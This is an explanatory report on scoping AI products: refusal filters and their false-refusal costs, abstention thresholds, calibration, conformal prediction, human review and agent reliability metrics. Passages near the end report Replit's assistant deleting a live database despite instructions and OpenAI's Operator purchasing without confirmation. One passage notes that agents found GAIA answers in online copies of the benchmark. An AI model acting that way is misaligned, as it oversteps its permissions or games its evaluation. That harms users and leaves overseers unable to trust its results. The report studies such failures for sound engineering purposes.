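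To achieve this, the filter refuses 3.9% of all traffic, or 392,000 requests. About 297,000 of these are common requests, and the system would have answered nearly all of them correctly. The filter refuses about 15 common requests for every failure it prevents. That may be worthwhile if a failure means a dangerous dose of medicine, but probably not if it means a wrong answer about baggage.

Some of the rare requests may be legitimate too. The filter rejects 95,000 of them, and the system would have answered 80% of those correctly. The company loses nothing by refusing them if they are requests for poems, but if they are questions about unusual bank accounts, the filter has turned away 76,000 more customers whom the system could have helped.

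Real filters can make a worse exchange than this one. Qian and colleagues report how many out-of-scope messages their best method let through at two settings. The table applies those figures to the same traffic, on the assumption that all the rare requests are out of scope:

| Filter | Common requests rejected | Rare requests let through | Failure rate among accepted requests | Traffic refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
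| None | 0% | 100% | 0.299% | 0% |
| Filter in the example | 3% | 5% | 0.110% | 3.9% |
| IBM method, looser setting | 5% | 27% | 0.157% | 5.7% |
| IBM method, stricter setting | 10% | 20% | 0.145% | 10.7% |

Moving from the looser setting to the stricter one nearly doubles the refusals but barely reduces the failure rate. Even a filter that blocked every rare request couldn't bring the rate below 0.1%, because the system fails that often on common requests. Past a certain point, the operator would do better to improve the answers than to tighten the filter.

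Larson and colleagues considered false refusals less serious than missed out-of-scope requests, because a user who gets a refusal can try again. This is reasonable for users who can easily reword a question, but less so for those with limited English or an urgent problem. IBM's customers also measure how many conversations their assistants complete without handing off to a person, and false refusals reduce that number.

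An average false refusal rate can hide large differences between groups of users. When Lei and colleagues added the system-prompt reminder to Mistral 24B, the model accepted 80% of in-scope questions in English but only 19% in Hindi. A company that tested the reminder only in English would have seen the model accept more in-scope questions and refuse more out-of-scope ones.

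## Abstaining and handing cases to a person

Even a perfect filter for out-of-scope requests does not remove the hard cases that a product is supposed to handle. When a bank's assistant receives a report of a lost card in a mixture of Hindi and English, it can answer anyway, ask a clarifying question, or abstain, which means declining to answer because it is too unsure. After abstaining, a system can hand the case to a person or simply stop, as a retinal screening system may do when a photograph is too blurred to grade.

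A system's coverage is the share of cases it answers, and its selective risk is the error rate among those cases. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (Salem, Pontes and colleagues, 2026) describes the usual design, in which software gives each case an uncertainty score and answers only if the score is below a threshold. Lowering the threshold reduces coverage. It also reduces selective risk if wrong answers tend to get higher uncertainty scores than right ones.

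Suppose an assistant receives 1,000 requests. It is more than 98% confident on 700 of them and gets 4 wrong. On another 200 its confidence is between 90% and 98%, and it gets 10 wrong. It gets 30 of the remaining 100 wrong. If an error costs the bank $500, a handover costs $10 and staff make no mistakes, the choices are:

| Answers if confidence is above | Coverage | Selective risk | Errors | Handovers | Total cost |
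|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No threshold | 100% | 4.4% | 44 | 0 | $22,000 |
| 90% | 90% | 1.6% | 14 | 100 | $8,000 |
| 98% | 70% | 0.6% | 4 | 300 | $5,000 |
| Hands over everything | 0% | None | 0 | 1,000 | $10,000 |

Real models often have a worse trade-off between the share of questions they answer and their error rate. *When Should a Language Model Trust Itself?* (2026) tested a Qwen model with 7 billion parameters on school science questions. When the model's average word probability determined which questions it answered, its error rate was 37% if it answered 80% of them, and it had to answer fewer than 1% to reduce the error rate to 10%. When the model instead checked its own answers, the error rate at 80% coverage was 27%, and it could answer 46% of the questions at a 10% error rate. The improvement was much smaller on a benchmark of common misconceptions, where two other models did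 worse with self-checking.

### When an answer is worth the risk

Let c be the probability that an answer is right, E the cost of an error and H the cost of a handover. The expected cost of answering is (1 − c)E, so the system should answer only if

(1 − c)E < H, or c > 1 − H/E

If an error costs $500 and handing a case to a person costs $10, the system should answer only when its confidence is above 1 − 10/500, or 98%. At 90% confidence, answering has an expected cost of $50, five times the cost of a handover. *Capability Self-Assessment in Large Language Models* (2026) traces this kind of rule to work by Chow in 1970.

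The rule applies to each case, not to the average. In the example, the 200 cases between 90% and 98% have an error rate of 5%, so each one costs $25 to answer but $10 to hand over. A manager might miss this and accept the 90% threshold because its selective risk, 1.6%, is below 2%.

Staff make mistakes too. If they get a share q of these cases wrong, a handover costs H + qE, and the confidence threshold becomes 1 − H/E − q. The threshold is 97% when q is 1%, and 88% when the cases are so hard that staff get 10% of them wrong.

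The costs also vary by request. A customer whose stolen card is being used may lose far more than $10 while waiting for a person, so the assistant should probably block the card immediately and hand over the rest of the request. The bank can unblock the card later if the block was a mistake.

### Where the confidence comes from

Software can estimate a language model's confidence by asking the model to state it in words, calculating the probability the model gave to its answer, or sampling several answers and measuring how far they agree. With any of these methods, the cost rule works only if the confidence is calibrated, meaning that answers with 98% confidence are right 98% of the time. Confidence must also tend to be higher for right answers than for wrong ones. A model that is right 70% of the time and always reports 70% is calibrated, but no threshold can separate its good answers from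 its bad ones.

Hobelsberger, Winner and colleagues (2025), in *Systematic Evaluation of Uncertainty Estimation Methods in Large Language Models*, compared these sources using a small Llama model. On school maths problems, the model's stated confidence averaged 98.8%, but its accuracy was 65%. If it had stated 98.8% every time, under the cost rule it would have answered every question, at an expected cost of about $175 each. Stated confidence also ranked answers poorly. A randomly chosen right answer had higher stated confidence than a randomly chosen wrong one 55% of the time, where chance is 50%. The figure was 84% when answers were ranked by their probability under the model.

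On trivia questions, the figures were 70% for stated confidence, 79% for agreement between samples and 84% for probability. But longer answers get lower probabilities, whether or not they are right. Measuring agreement requires several runs and fails when the model repeats the same mistake.

A model's confidence becomes less reliable on unfamiliar inputs. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) trained an 8-billion-parameter model on maths problems to give calibrated confidence, then tested it on maths and general questions. The calibration gap in the table is the average difference between confidence and accuracy, in percentage points.

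| Source of confidence | Right answer ranked higher: maths | General | Calibration gap: maths | General |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated | 82% | 69% | 14 | 31 |
| Token probabilities | 84% | 70% | 15 | 31 |
| Agreement between samples | 85% | 71% | 18 | 31 |

The three sources may have declined together because they overlap in this test. The token probabilities came from the digits of the stated confidence, and the agreement method averaged the stated confidence of samples that gave the most common answer. The general questions were also harder for the model, and its accuracy fell from 65% to 44%.

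The researchers looked for a confidence threshold that would keep the error rate below 20% with statistical confidence. The model could answer 86% of maths questions under this limit, but it had to abstain on all the general questions because no threshold met the limit. If its confidence scores had ranked every correct answer above every wrong one, it could have answered about 55% of them. Extra training on examples whose target confidence was spread evenly from low to high raised coverage on the general questions to 20%. The researchers set the threshold using labelled questions similar to those the model would face. An operator who reused the maths threshold on general questions would have had no warning that it didn't meet the error limit there.

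These methods can also misjudge easy requests that have several right answers. *Why Don't You Know?* (2026) tested 16 methods on five models with matched versions of 539 questions, in which one version had a single right answer, another accepted any of several, and a third was too vague to answer. All the methods did worse when several answers were acceptable. Stated confidence, for example, dropped from 0.61 on the first version to 0.26 on the second, on a scale where 0 is random and 1 is perfect. If a user asks for an animal that lives in the desert, a model may name a different one each time and look unsure although every answer is right.

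Vague questions, by contrast, made the models look more certain than they should have been. Asking for clarification of such a question usually takes less effort than handing the case to a person.

### Conformal prediction

Conformal prediction turns a model's scores into a list of possible answers that contains the right one with a chosen probability. It makes no assumption about how good the model is, though a poor model will give long lists. Ding, Fermanian and Salmon (2025), in *Conformal Prediction for Long-Tailed Classification*, apply it to photographs of plants. For lists that contain the right species at least 90% of the time, the procedure is:

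1. Take 999 labelled photographs that the model did not see in training.
2. Score each one as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the correct species.
3. Sort the scores from lowest to highest and note the 900th.
4. For a new photograph, list every species whose score is no higher than that.

This works if the new photograph is exchangeable with the old ones, meaning that all 1,000 photographs are equally likely to come in any order. The new photograph's score is then equally likely to have any rank from 1 to 1,000, so it has a 90% chance of being among the lowest 900. Researchers call this probability "coverage", a term they also use for the share of cases that a system answers.

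A product could answer when the list has one entry and hand the case to a person when it has more. But the 90% applies to all lists together, and one-entry lists may be wrong more often. A related method, conformal risk control, targets selective risk directly. As Salem and colleagues describe it, the operator tries a range of thresholds on labelled cases, calculates an upper limit for each on the error rate among answered cases, and picks the most permissive threshold whose limit is within the acceptable error rate.

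Exchangeability fails when the inputs change. *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models* (2025) gives more weight to old cases that resemble the new ones. This improved results but requires a batch of prompts from the new domain. The guarantee can also fail when the inputs stay the same. *Auditing Conformal Prediction for Language Models Under Inference-Time Model Shift* (Doula and Mühlhäuser, 2026) tested eight language models whose settings changed after calibration, as happens when an operator compresses a model to save memory or alters how randomly it picks words. Tests that kept the settings fixed could substantially overstate how often the lists contained the right answer in use. An operator should therefore recalibrate after changing the model's settings, even if customers' questions stay the same.

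### How an average guarantee hides the tail

A guarantee that the lists contain the right answer in 95% of all cases allows a much lower rate for a small group. If a group makes up 1% of cases and its lists contain the right answer only 50% of the time, a rate of 95.5% on the other cases brings the average to 95%. Even if the group's lists never contained the right answer, a rate of 96% on the other cases would be enough.

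Ding and colleagues found this pattern in plant photographs covering 1,081 species. When the lists were guaranteed to contain the right species 90% of the time overall, they averaged 1.6 species, but for 421 species they contained the right answer less than half the time. Requiring 90% for every species separately fixed this but made the lists useless, with an average of 780 species. A compromise that adjusts each score for how common the species is produced lists averaging 2.6 species and left 180 species below 50%.

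Salem and colleagues found a similar problem with abstention. When the mix of groups changed after calibration, a single threshold exceeded the error budget in up to 47% of trials. Using separate thresholds for groups, such as subjects and difficulty levels, eliminated the observable violations on one benchmark for two of three models, but coverage fell by 22 to 37 percentage points. On a harder benchmark, one of those two models abstained on everything.

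Setting a separate threshold for each group requires enough labelled examples from every group, and rare groups have few. The operator also has to know which groups to look for. *Conformity Breaks Conformal Prediction* (2026) cites a proof that, without assumptions about the data, no method can give an exact guarantee for each individual input.

### How people respond to a machine's answer

A handover helps only if the person does better than the system. This is less likely if the person sees the system's answer first, because of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's recommendation despite evidence against it. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI in clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from a new AI product. The first 10 suggestions were all correct, to build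 trust, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. When the suggestion was wrong, the share of mammograms rated correctly fell from 80% to 20% for inexperienced radiologists and from 82% to 46% for very experienced ones.

The product was simulated, and a real one with so many errors might soon lose its users' trust. Still, training users doesn't seem to remove the problem. NEJM Clinician reports a trial with 44 physicians who had completed a 20-hour course on AI and could consult ChatGPT on six invented cases. Those given advice with deliberate errors scored significantly lower on diagnosis than those given correct advice.

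Adding an explanation does not reliably solve the problem either. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of medical education, notes that explanations can increase people's trust in wrong recommendations. It also reports that people defer to the software more when its output is harder to check, as it probably is in rare cases. A safer design would probably show the person the original request and ask for a judgment before revealing the system's answer, though each handover would take longer.

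### Catching errors that nobody has flagged

When a system hands over a case, it indicates that the case needs attention. Many organisations also ask people to check answers the system was confident about, which is harder. In *Looks Fine to Me*, Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues (2026) had 36 people complete programming tasks with an AI agent that sometimes wrote code with a hidden defect. The code passed the automatic checks, which participants knew covered only basic functions. They fixed the defect in 28 of 71 tasks. They rated their confidence 4 or 5 out of 5 in 79% of the tasks where they missed the defect and gave a rating.

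Participants who fixed a defect spent an average of 10.8 minutes on the task, compared with 5.8 minutes for those who missed one. Advanced programmers fixed 57% of the defects and beginners fixed 17%. Experience with AI agents made no measurable difference.

Attention seemed to fade quickly after a visible failure. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came directly after a task in which the agent had visibly failed, and 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. These numbers are small, and over the whole study people were no better at catching defects after a visible failure than before one.

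The agent in that experiment made errors in two thirds of the tasks, so a reviewer of a good product would have far fewer errors to find. *Explanatory Engagement Under Rare Anomalous Failure* (2026) summarises older research on monitoring, which found that people detect fewer signals as the signals become rarer and as they spend longer watching for them. If a product makes one error in 1,000 answers and a reviewer reads 100 a day, the reviewer will see an error about once every ten working days. An operator could add known errors to the queue to measure how many the reviewer catches, which might also keep the reviewer alert.

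Staff can also lose their skills. Bainbridge's 1983 paper "Ironies of automation", which Dissanayake and colleagues cite, pointed out that automating routine work removes the practice people need to step in when the automation fails. Staff who used to handle 50 ordinary lost-card reports a day may now see only the five strangest. One way to preserve their skills is to send them some routine cases, even though the system could answer these more cheaply.

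### Staffing

Human review is already common. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) cites a study of 86 deployed agent systems, of which 74% relied mainly on people to evaluate the results and 68% ran for at most ten steps before a person intervened.

How much human review an AI system needs depends on more than its accuracy. Chatrath, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *READY or Not*, tested 16 AI systems on 750 audits of patient records, using a policy that sent some completed audits to a clinician. By itself, OpenAI's GPT-5.4 was right 72.8% of the time, and Anthropic's Sonnet 5 was right 72.5% of the time. To show statistically that the system and clinicians together were at least 76% reliable, clinicians had to review 39.2% of cases with GPT-5.4 but only 29.6% with Sonnet 5, nearly a quarter fewer.

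Handovers also arrive unevenly. Suppose a bank receives 10,000 requests a day and hands over 4% of them, and each handover takes ten minutes. That is 67 hours of work a day, enough for about ten people. If fraudsters try a new trick and the handover rate rises to 12%, the same ten people can handle only a third of the cases, and the queue grows by about 800 customers a day. The bank is then tempted to lower the confidence threshold to reduce handovers, just when the inputs are unfamiliar and the model's confidence is least reliable. Keeping spare staff would avoid this, but it makes each handover more expensive in normal times.

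### Where people go after a refusal

Some products abstain without offering to pass the case to a person, and some users give up before they reach one. A product's error rate doesn't include what happens to these users next. One objection to narrow products is that users they turn away will ask an open-ended chatbot instead, which only moves the risk elsewhere.

Suppose an assistant would get 20% of a certain kind of hard question wrong, so its operator has it refuse them all. If half of the customers then ask staff, who are wrong 2% of the time, and the other half ask a general chatbot, which is wrong 30% of the time, 16% of customers still get a wrong answer. If they all ask the chatbot, 30% do, which is worse than if the assistant had answered, even though the assistant itself no longer makes errors on these questions.

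Direct evidence on how often this happens is hard to find. Many people ask ChatGPT for information and advice, but OpenAI's usage studies classify what they ask without recording whether another service turned them away first.

Whether people are worse off taking a refused question to a general chatbot depends on the subject. The British government found that GOV.UK Chat scores higher than consumer assistants on questions about government, which suggests that people get less accurate answers when they leave it. But GOV.UK Chat might also have got the questions it declines wrong. On subjects where a general chatbot is stronger than the scoped product, people may be better off after a refusal. Even then, a general chatbot can't see a bank customer's account or block a card, and the bank is unlikely to honour what the chatbot promises.

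An operator could measure displacement by randomly refusing half of a set of borderline requests, handing the rest to staff, and asking the users in both groups a week later where they got their answer and whether it was right. Until someone does this, the cost rule should at least assign a penalty above zero to refusing without a handover, because a rule that sets this penalty at zero will always favour refusing.

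## Measuring and engineering reliability inside the scope

After deciding which requests its product should handle, an operator needs to know how reliably the product handles them. Average accuracy is a poor guide to this. Suppose two booking agents both succeed 90% of the time. The first has a 90% chance of success on every task, while the second always succeeds on 90% of tasks and always fails on the rest. If eight customers bring the same task, the first agent has a 43% chance (0.9⁸) of serving all eight correctly. The second agent's chance, averaged across tasks, is still 90%.

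Researchers call this measure pass^k, the probability that a system succeeds on all of k attempts at the same task. If p is the success rate on one task, pass^k is the average of pᵏ over all tasks. It is easily confused with pass@k, the probability of at least one success in k attempts, which is almost 100% for the first agent when k is eight. *ReliabilityBench* (2026) cites an early result in which agents that succeeded on 60% of single runs could have a consistency of only 25% over several runs.

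The operator can make the second agent dependable by excluding the tenth of tasks that it fails, provided that software can recognise them. For example, if the agent always fails on group bookings and succeeds on everything else, the product can send group bookings to staff. This doesn't work for the first agent, because it is equally likely to fail on any task.

### Four dimensions of reliability

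Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability*, looked at how aviation, nuclear power and other safety-critical industries define reliability. They found four recurring concerns and turned them into measures for AI agents, each scored from 0 to 1:

| Dimension | What it covers | Main formula |
|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Whether repeated runs give the same result, take similar steps and cost about the same | For results: the average of (2p − 1)² over all tasks, where p is the share of runs that succeed |
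| Robustness | Whether the agent copes with reworded instructions, failing tools and changed data formats | Accuracy under the change divided by normal accuracy, with a maximum of 1 |
| Predictability | Whether the agent's confidence matches its results | 1 minus the average of (c − y)², where c is the confidence and y is 1 for a success and 0 for a failure |
| Safety | How often the agent breaks a rule, and how badly | 1 minus the share of tasks with a violation times the average severity of those violations |

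The overall score is the average of the first three. Rabanser and colleagues report safety separately because an average could hide an agent that behaves well 99% of the time and causes a catastrophe the other 1%.

The first booking agent's results have a consistency of (2 × 0.9 − 1)², or 0.64, and the second's have a consistency of 1. An agent that always failed would also score 1, since the formula measures only whether results repeat. Scores based on a few runs tend to be too high. With five runs per task, an agent that succeeded half the time on every task would average 0.2 instead of the true value of 0.

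The researchers tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between early 2024 and mid-2026, on two benchmarks. GAIA tests general assistants on questions that can require browsing the web, reading files and reasoning in several steps, and the study used 165 of these questions. τ-bench simulates customer service, and the researchers used its airline tasks, in which an agent talks to a simulated customer and looks up or changes bookings. An automatic check compares the final state of the database with the correct one. Earlier researchers had found errors in 24 of the 50 airline tasks, so this study used only the other 26.

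Each agent attempted every task five times. The researchers turned off random word choice where the model allowed it, so some of the remaining variation came from sources such as rounding and server load. They had a language model write five versions of each instruction in the style of real users, with typos and abbreviations. In other tests, they renamed data fields, changed date formats and made tools fail. After each task, the agent rated its confidence from 0 to 100, and another language model checked whether the agent had broken any rules.

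### What the tests found

Over 24 months of model releases, reliability rose moderately on the airline tasks and barely on GAIA, while accuracy rose steadily on both. Reliability may have risen more on the airline tasks because their structure makes consistent behaviour easier. Rabanser and colleagues caution that other factors, such as the difficulty of the benchmarks or the way they ran the tests, may also have contributed.

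Their results for reworded instructions fit the first explanation. Most leading models lost little accuracy on the airline tasks when the wording changed, but several lost a lot on GAIA. The researchers suggest that an airline agent has only a few valid actions to choose from, so a slight misreading often still leads to the same action. On GAIA, the same misreading can lead the agent to search for something else, and later steps build on the mistake. If this is right, restricting an agent's actions limits the damage it can do and also makes it more robust to unusual wording.

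The high scores for coping with failed tools are weaker evidence. The test made 20% of tool calls fail, but the published procedure then retried each failed call up to three times, with a 30%, 50% and 70% chance of success on the first, second and third retries. So only about 2% of calls would have ended in a failure the agent had to handle.

Larger models were often no more consistent than smaller ones, perhaps because they can find more ways to solve a task. Agents tended to choose similar kinds of action in each run but in a different order. Newer models' confidence matched their average success rate better than older models' did, but on GAIA they were no better at identifying which tasks they had failed.

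Princeton's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker*, the project's dashboard, describes the changes since the first version of the study. The researchers corrected the consistency formula, which had scored every task with mixed results as zero, so the early consistency figures aren't comparable with the current ones. They also blocked several ways agents could find the GAIA answers, including online copies of the benchmark. All four models added since then were noticeably more accurate, but on GAIA neither GPT-5.5 nor Claude Opus 4.7 was more reliable than its predecessor. The newest model on the dashboard dates from May 2026, so these results may not hold for current models.

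The table combines scores from Princeton's *GPT-5.2 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* and Princeton's *Agent: GPT-5.5*:

| | GPT-5.2, airline tasks | GPT-5.5, airline tasks | GPT-5.5, GAIA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 60.3% | 79.5% | 62.8% |
| Consistency | 0.80 | 0.84 | 0.61 |
| Predictability | 0.69 | 0.84 | 0.80 |
| Robustness | 0.92 | 0.97 | 0.95 |
| Overall reliability | 0.81 | 0.89 | 0.79 |
| Safety | 0.97 | 0.96 | 1.00 |

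GPT-5.5's overall scores on the two benchmarks differ mainly because its consistency differs between them. Whether reliability lags behind accuracy depends partly on how one measures progress. Between GPT-5.2 and GPT-5.5, accuracy on the airline tasks rose by 19 points, while the reliability score rose by only 0.08 on a scale where 1 is perfect. But relative to how far each was from perfect, the two improved by similar amounts. The error rate fell by 48%, and the reliability score's distance from 1 fell by 42%.

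Princeton's *GPT-5.5 on τ-bench (airline, clean)* shows that the agent broke at least one rule in 6.4% of cases, despite its safety score of 0.96. The average severity was 0.6, on a scale where a medium violation counts as 0.5 and a high one as 1. Few airlines would accept violations this frequent and severe from a system that issues refunds by itself.

A high reliability score isn't enough to justify using an agent. In Princeton's *Benchmark: GAIA*, an agent with 26% accuracy and another with 76% accuracy have the same overall reliability, 0.82. An operator should set separate minimums for accuracy, reliability and safety.

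### How much reliability a product needs

Rabanser and colleagues argue that reliability requirements should rise with an agent's autonomy. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the rest may be a useful assistant if a person approves its work, but unacceptable if its actions take effect immediately. Human approval justifies a lower standard only if the person catches the errors, and in the programming experiment described earlier, people fixed fewer than half of the hidden defects.

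In *New Paper*, a blog post about the study, Rabanser, Kapoor and Narayanan think that separate measures of reliability would become unnecessary only if accuracy reached 99.9% to 99.999% for high-stakes autonomous work. They doubt that agents based on language models are on track to reach that level. They expect going from 99% to 99.9% to be about as hard as going from 90% to 99%, so they don't expect agents to be fully reliable in three years, as a straight-line continuation of the current trend would imply. Both views are predictions that the study can't settle.

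### Checking inputs and outputs

Operators can add ordinary engineering measures around a model without waiting for a more reliable one. Rabanser and colleagues recommend many of these measures, but their study doesn't test how well they work. Each measure catches only some failures.

Input validation catches malformed or impossible data before it reaches the model, such as a booking number that doesn't exist or a return flight that leaves before the outbound one. It should cover data from other software as well as from customers. Suppose an airline updates its database so that a departure time appears as "2:00 PM" in a renamed field instead of "14:00:00" in the old one. A format check will detect the change at once. Without one, the agent may read the time correctly in most conversations and misread it in a few. Validation doesn't catch a request that is well formed but unusual, such as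 a refund for a passenger who died between two flights.

Checks on outputs and actions can catch errors whatever their cause. On the airline tasks, the most common violations were wrong charges and refunds. Ordinary software can block any refund larger than the amount the customer paid. It can also stop the agent from opening an account until the customer has passed an identity check. It can't easily detect whether the agent has accepted a false story about a bereavement, because that requires judgment about what the customer wrote.

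These checks are more dependable than instructions to the model. Rabanser and colleagues cite Replit's AI assistant, which deleted a live company database despite instructions forbidding it, and OpenAI's Operator, which made a purchase without the user's confirmation. Software that withheld permission to delete the database would have prevented the first failure, and software that held every payment until the user pressed a button would have prevented the second.

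A reliable check also lets an agent retry failed tasks. If software can detect whether an attempt succeeded, an agent with a 90% chance of success on every task will succeed within three independent attempts 99.9% of the time. An agent that always fails the same tenth of tasks gains nothing from retrying. Retrying therefore helps the inconsistent agent, which is harder than the consistent one to fix by narrowing the scope. But retrying is safe only if a failed attempt has no lasting effect. An agent that sends a refund, fails to record it and starts again may pay the customer twice.

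### Redundancy and shared mistakes

Aircraft carry backup systems because two independent parts seldom fail together. An operator could similarly ask three language models a yes-or-no question and take the majority answer. If each model is wrong 10% of the time and their errors are independent, the majority is wrong 2.8% of the time. If the models always make the same errors, the majority is wrong 10% of the time. If all three are wrong together on 8% of questions and make their other errors independently, the majority is still wrong about 8.1% of the time, so the extra models hardly help.

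Different companies' models tend to make the same mistakes. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) compared forecasts by GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions. The correlation between two models' errors averaged 0.77, compared with a typical 0.1 to 0.3 between people. If the three models' errors are about equally large, averaging their forecasts reduces the variance of the error by only about 15%, compared with 53% if the correlation were 0.2. The paper found a similar correlation after removing questions whose answers might have been in the training data.

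Forecasting may exaggerate how often models make the same errors, because a surprising event makes nearly every forecaster wrong in the same direction. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) avoids this by using multiple-choice questions and measuring how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. This agreement was substantially higher between models from the same developer or with the same underlying architecture, and between more accurate models. Using models from two developers therefore probably helps, but the benefit may shrink as models improve.

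A model that checks another model's work may also miss its errors, since both may make the same mistake. Disagreement between models is still a useful reason to hand a case to a person, but agreement is weak evidence that an answer is right, especially on rare inputs for which all the models had few training examples. Pairing a model with something that works differently, such as a database lookup or a fixed rule, should protect better than adding a similar model.

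### Safe fallback states

When a check fails or a tool stops responding, the product needs a safe state to fall back to. A self-driving car can pull over, and an airline's AI agent can leave the booking unchanged and alert staff. Simply stopping may not be safe, since an agent that cancels a customer's old flight and stops before booking the new one leaves them without a flight. The software should reserve the new seat first, or ensure that either both steps complete or neither does.

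Under the EU's AI Act, providers may make high-risk systems robust through technical redundancy, including backup or fail-safe plans. Gardhouse and colleagues consider this too narrow for agents. A backup takes over when a component stops working, but an agent can pursue its goal in a way nobody intended while every component works normally, so a backup is useful only if something detects that the system needs it.

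### Releasing and updating the product

Staged release applies Waymo's step-by-step approach to new versions of a product. An operator can first run a new version in a sandbox, where its actions have no real effect, then give it a small share of traffic, and increase that share if it meets set minimum levels. The early stages may be too small to reveal rare faults. If a new version receives 100 requests a day and mishandles one in 1,000, the operator would need to run it for about a month to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one failure.

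Monitoring catches changes that begin after release, such as new kinds of request or an altered database. Direct measurement is slow when failures are rare. If the failure rate doubles from 0.3% to 0.6% and staff check 200 answers a day, they will find an average of 1.2 failures a day instead of 0.6, and will probably need about two weeks to be confident that something has changed. Indirect signs can appear sooner, such as a jump in blocked refunds or handovers, or an agent calling its tools more often than usual. But a more sensitive alarm gives more false warnings, which staff may learn to ignore.

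Reviewing incidents helps operators prevent similar failures. After an agent refunds the wrong passenger, for example, the operator can add that conversation to its tests, look for similar cases in the logs and write a rule that blocks the mistake. This is useful for rare inputs because real traffic includes cases that nobody thought to test. Rabanser and colleagues propose shared databases of agent failures, modelled on aviation's incident reporting system, so that companies can learn from each other's mistakes. They also argue that their measures could have revealed the weaknesses behind the Replit and Operator incidents before release, but they made this judgment in hindsight and didn't test those systems.

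Rollback restores the previous version of the product when a new one fails. It doesn't undo what the new version has already done, such as sending emails or money to customers, so an operator also needs a record of every action and a way to reverse as many as possible. If another company runs the model, rollback depends on that company continuing to offer the old version.

An operator should repeat its tests after every change to the model or its instructions, because even small changes to the instructions can alter the model's behaviour. It should compare the versions task by task, since a better average can hide new failures. If an update fixes 10% of tasks and breaks another 5%, accuracy rises by five points, but customers with the newly broken tasks lose a service that used to work. This comparison matters most for a product that became dependable by excluding the tasks its model failed,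 because the new model may fail different ones.

The AI Act gives much of this work to providers of high-risk systems, who must manage risks throughout a system's life. Gardhouse and colleagues point out that the organisations that deploy these systems have few performance-related duties beyond keeping logs and monitoring. Yet these organisations often choose an agent's tools, permissions and operating environment, and may have the most control over how it behaves.

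### The distance from aviation's targets

Aviation aims for no more than one catastrophic failure per billion flight hours. Testing alone can't practically show this, because by the rule of three it would take 3 billion hours without a catastrophic failure, or about 34 years of continuous flight by 10,000 aircraft. Aviation therefore also relies on other evidence. Flight-critical software must behave deterministically, always producing the same outputs from the same inputs. Engineers analyse how each part can fail, test equipment in extreme conditions, and require the failures with the worst consequences to be the least likely.

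Public tests of language-model agents can show far less. Five attempts at each of 26 airline tasks make 130 runs. Even if an agent passed them all and the runs were independent, this would show only that its failure rate was below about 2.3%. Repeated attempts at one task aren't independent, so counting tasks instead of runs gives a more realistic limit of about 12%. An operator can run many more tests, but showing 99.999% accuracy would take about 300,000 tests without a failure.

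The comparison is a little unfair, because aviation's target covers only catastrophic failures while the benchmarks count every failed task. An operator that cares mainly about severe failures can demonstrate much lower failure rates by testing each layer of protection separately. Suppose an agent proposes a dangerously large payment in fewer than one in 1,000 cases, and a software check lets through fewer than one in 10,000 of those. If the two failures are independent, such a payment goes out less than once in 10 million cases. Showing this directly would take 30 million tests without a failure, but about 3,000 such tests of the agent and 30,000 of the check would support the two figures.

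Safety engineers combine evidence in much the same way, but the method's weak point is that it assumes failures are independent. If someone enters the wrong fare in the database, the agent may propose the wrong refund and the check may approve it, because both rely on the same record. The method also works only for failures that a rule can define, and no simple check can recognise every piece of harmful advice in a free-text answer.

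### Whether engineers can specify the environment

One objection to borrowing methods from safety engineering is that they assume a specified environment. Classical reliability is the probability that a system works without failure for a stated period under stated conditions. To calculate it, engineers need a definition of failure, a description of the demands on the system and a limit on its operating conditions. Rabanser and colleagues acknowledge that all three are often missing for AI agents. An agent may reach the right result by an unsafe route, encounter web pages and requests that nobody listed in advance, and keep running while the software around it changes. They present their scores as a practical starting point and don't claim to estimate classical reliability.

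Narrowing a system's scope can make its failures, demand and operating conditions much easier to specify. An airline can define failure as a wrong refund, a wrong booking or an answer that contradicts its policy. It can use last month's requests to describe demand, and limit the operating conditions to certain languages, fare types and versions of its database. The developer of an open-ended assistant can't do this for everything the assistant might be asked. The airline's description will still be incomplete, since last month's requests won't reflect events such as a strike next month. But the airline can enforce some of the limits with software and repeat its tests when the other conditions change.

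Writing a good specification is hard even for a small domain. The airline part of τ-bench covers one invented company with written policies and a fixed set of tools, yet nearly half of its tasks contained errors such as wrong answers or ambiguous instructions. When Rabanser and colleagues removed those tasks, the agents' accuracy rose significantly and their confidence matched their results better, because some of their apparent mistakes had been caused by errors in the test.

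For some narrow tasks, people disagree about what counts as a right answer. Gardhouse and colleagues give the example of an agent that allocates limited housing assistance, where efficiency, fairness and local priorities can favor different decisions. A housing office could still test whether the agent follows the eligibility rules and treats identical applications alike. But it would have to decide how to weigh the competing priorities before it could measure how often the agent gets the allocation wrong.

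## Whether specialised systems handle rare cases better than general models

An operator that has settled its product's scope still has to choose between a general model and a system specialised for the subject. Specialising a system means changing what it knows or how it answers, for example by training it on text from one field, connecting it to chosen sources or tuning it to one group of users. This doesn't have to limit what people can do with the product. OpenEvidence, an AI tool for doctors, is specialised because it answers from medical literature, but doctors can ask it about any disease in any words they like. So the benefits of filters and limits on actions don't show that a specialised system gives better answers to the rare questions that remain in scope.

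### The case for breadth and the case for specialisation

A general model's main advantage is the variety of its training data. Rare cases often involve more than one field. A doctor treating a farmer for pesticide poisoning needs some chemistry, and a patient may describe the symptoms in words that no journal uses. *Benchmarking large language models for HIV medical decision support* found that most medical models did no better than several general ones. It suggests that medical models often learn from narrow collections, such as journal articles and clinical notes, which may not capture how people write in practice. Extra training on one field can also make a model lose some of its earlier knowledge. But the models also differed in age and size, so the result doesn't show that medical training is useless.

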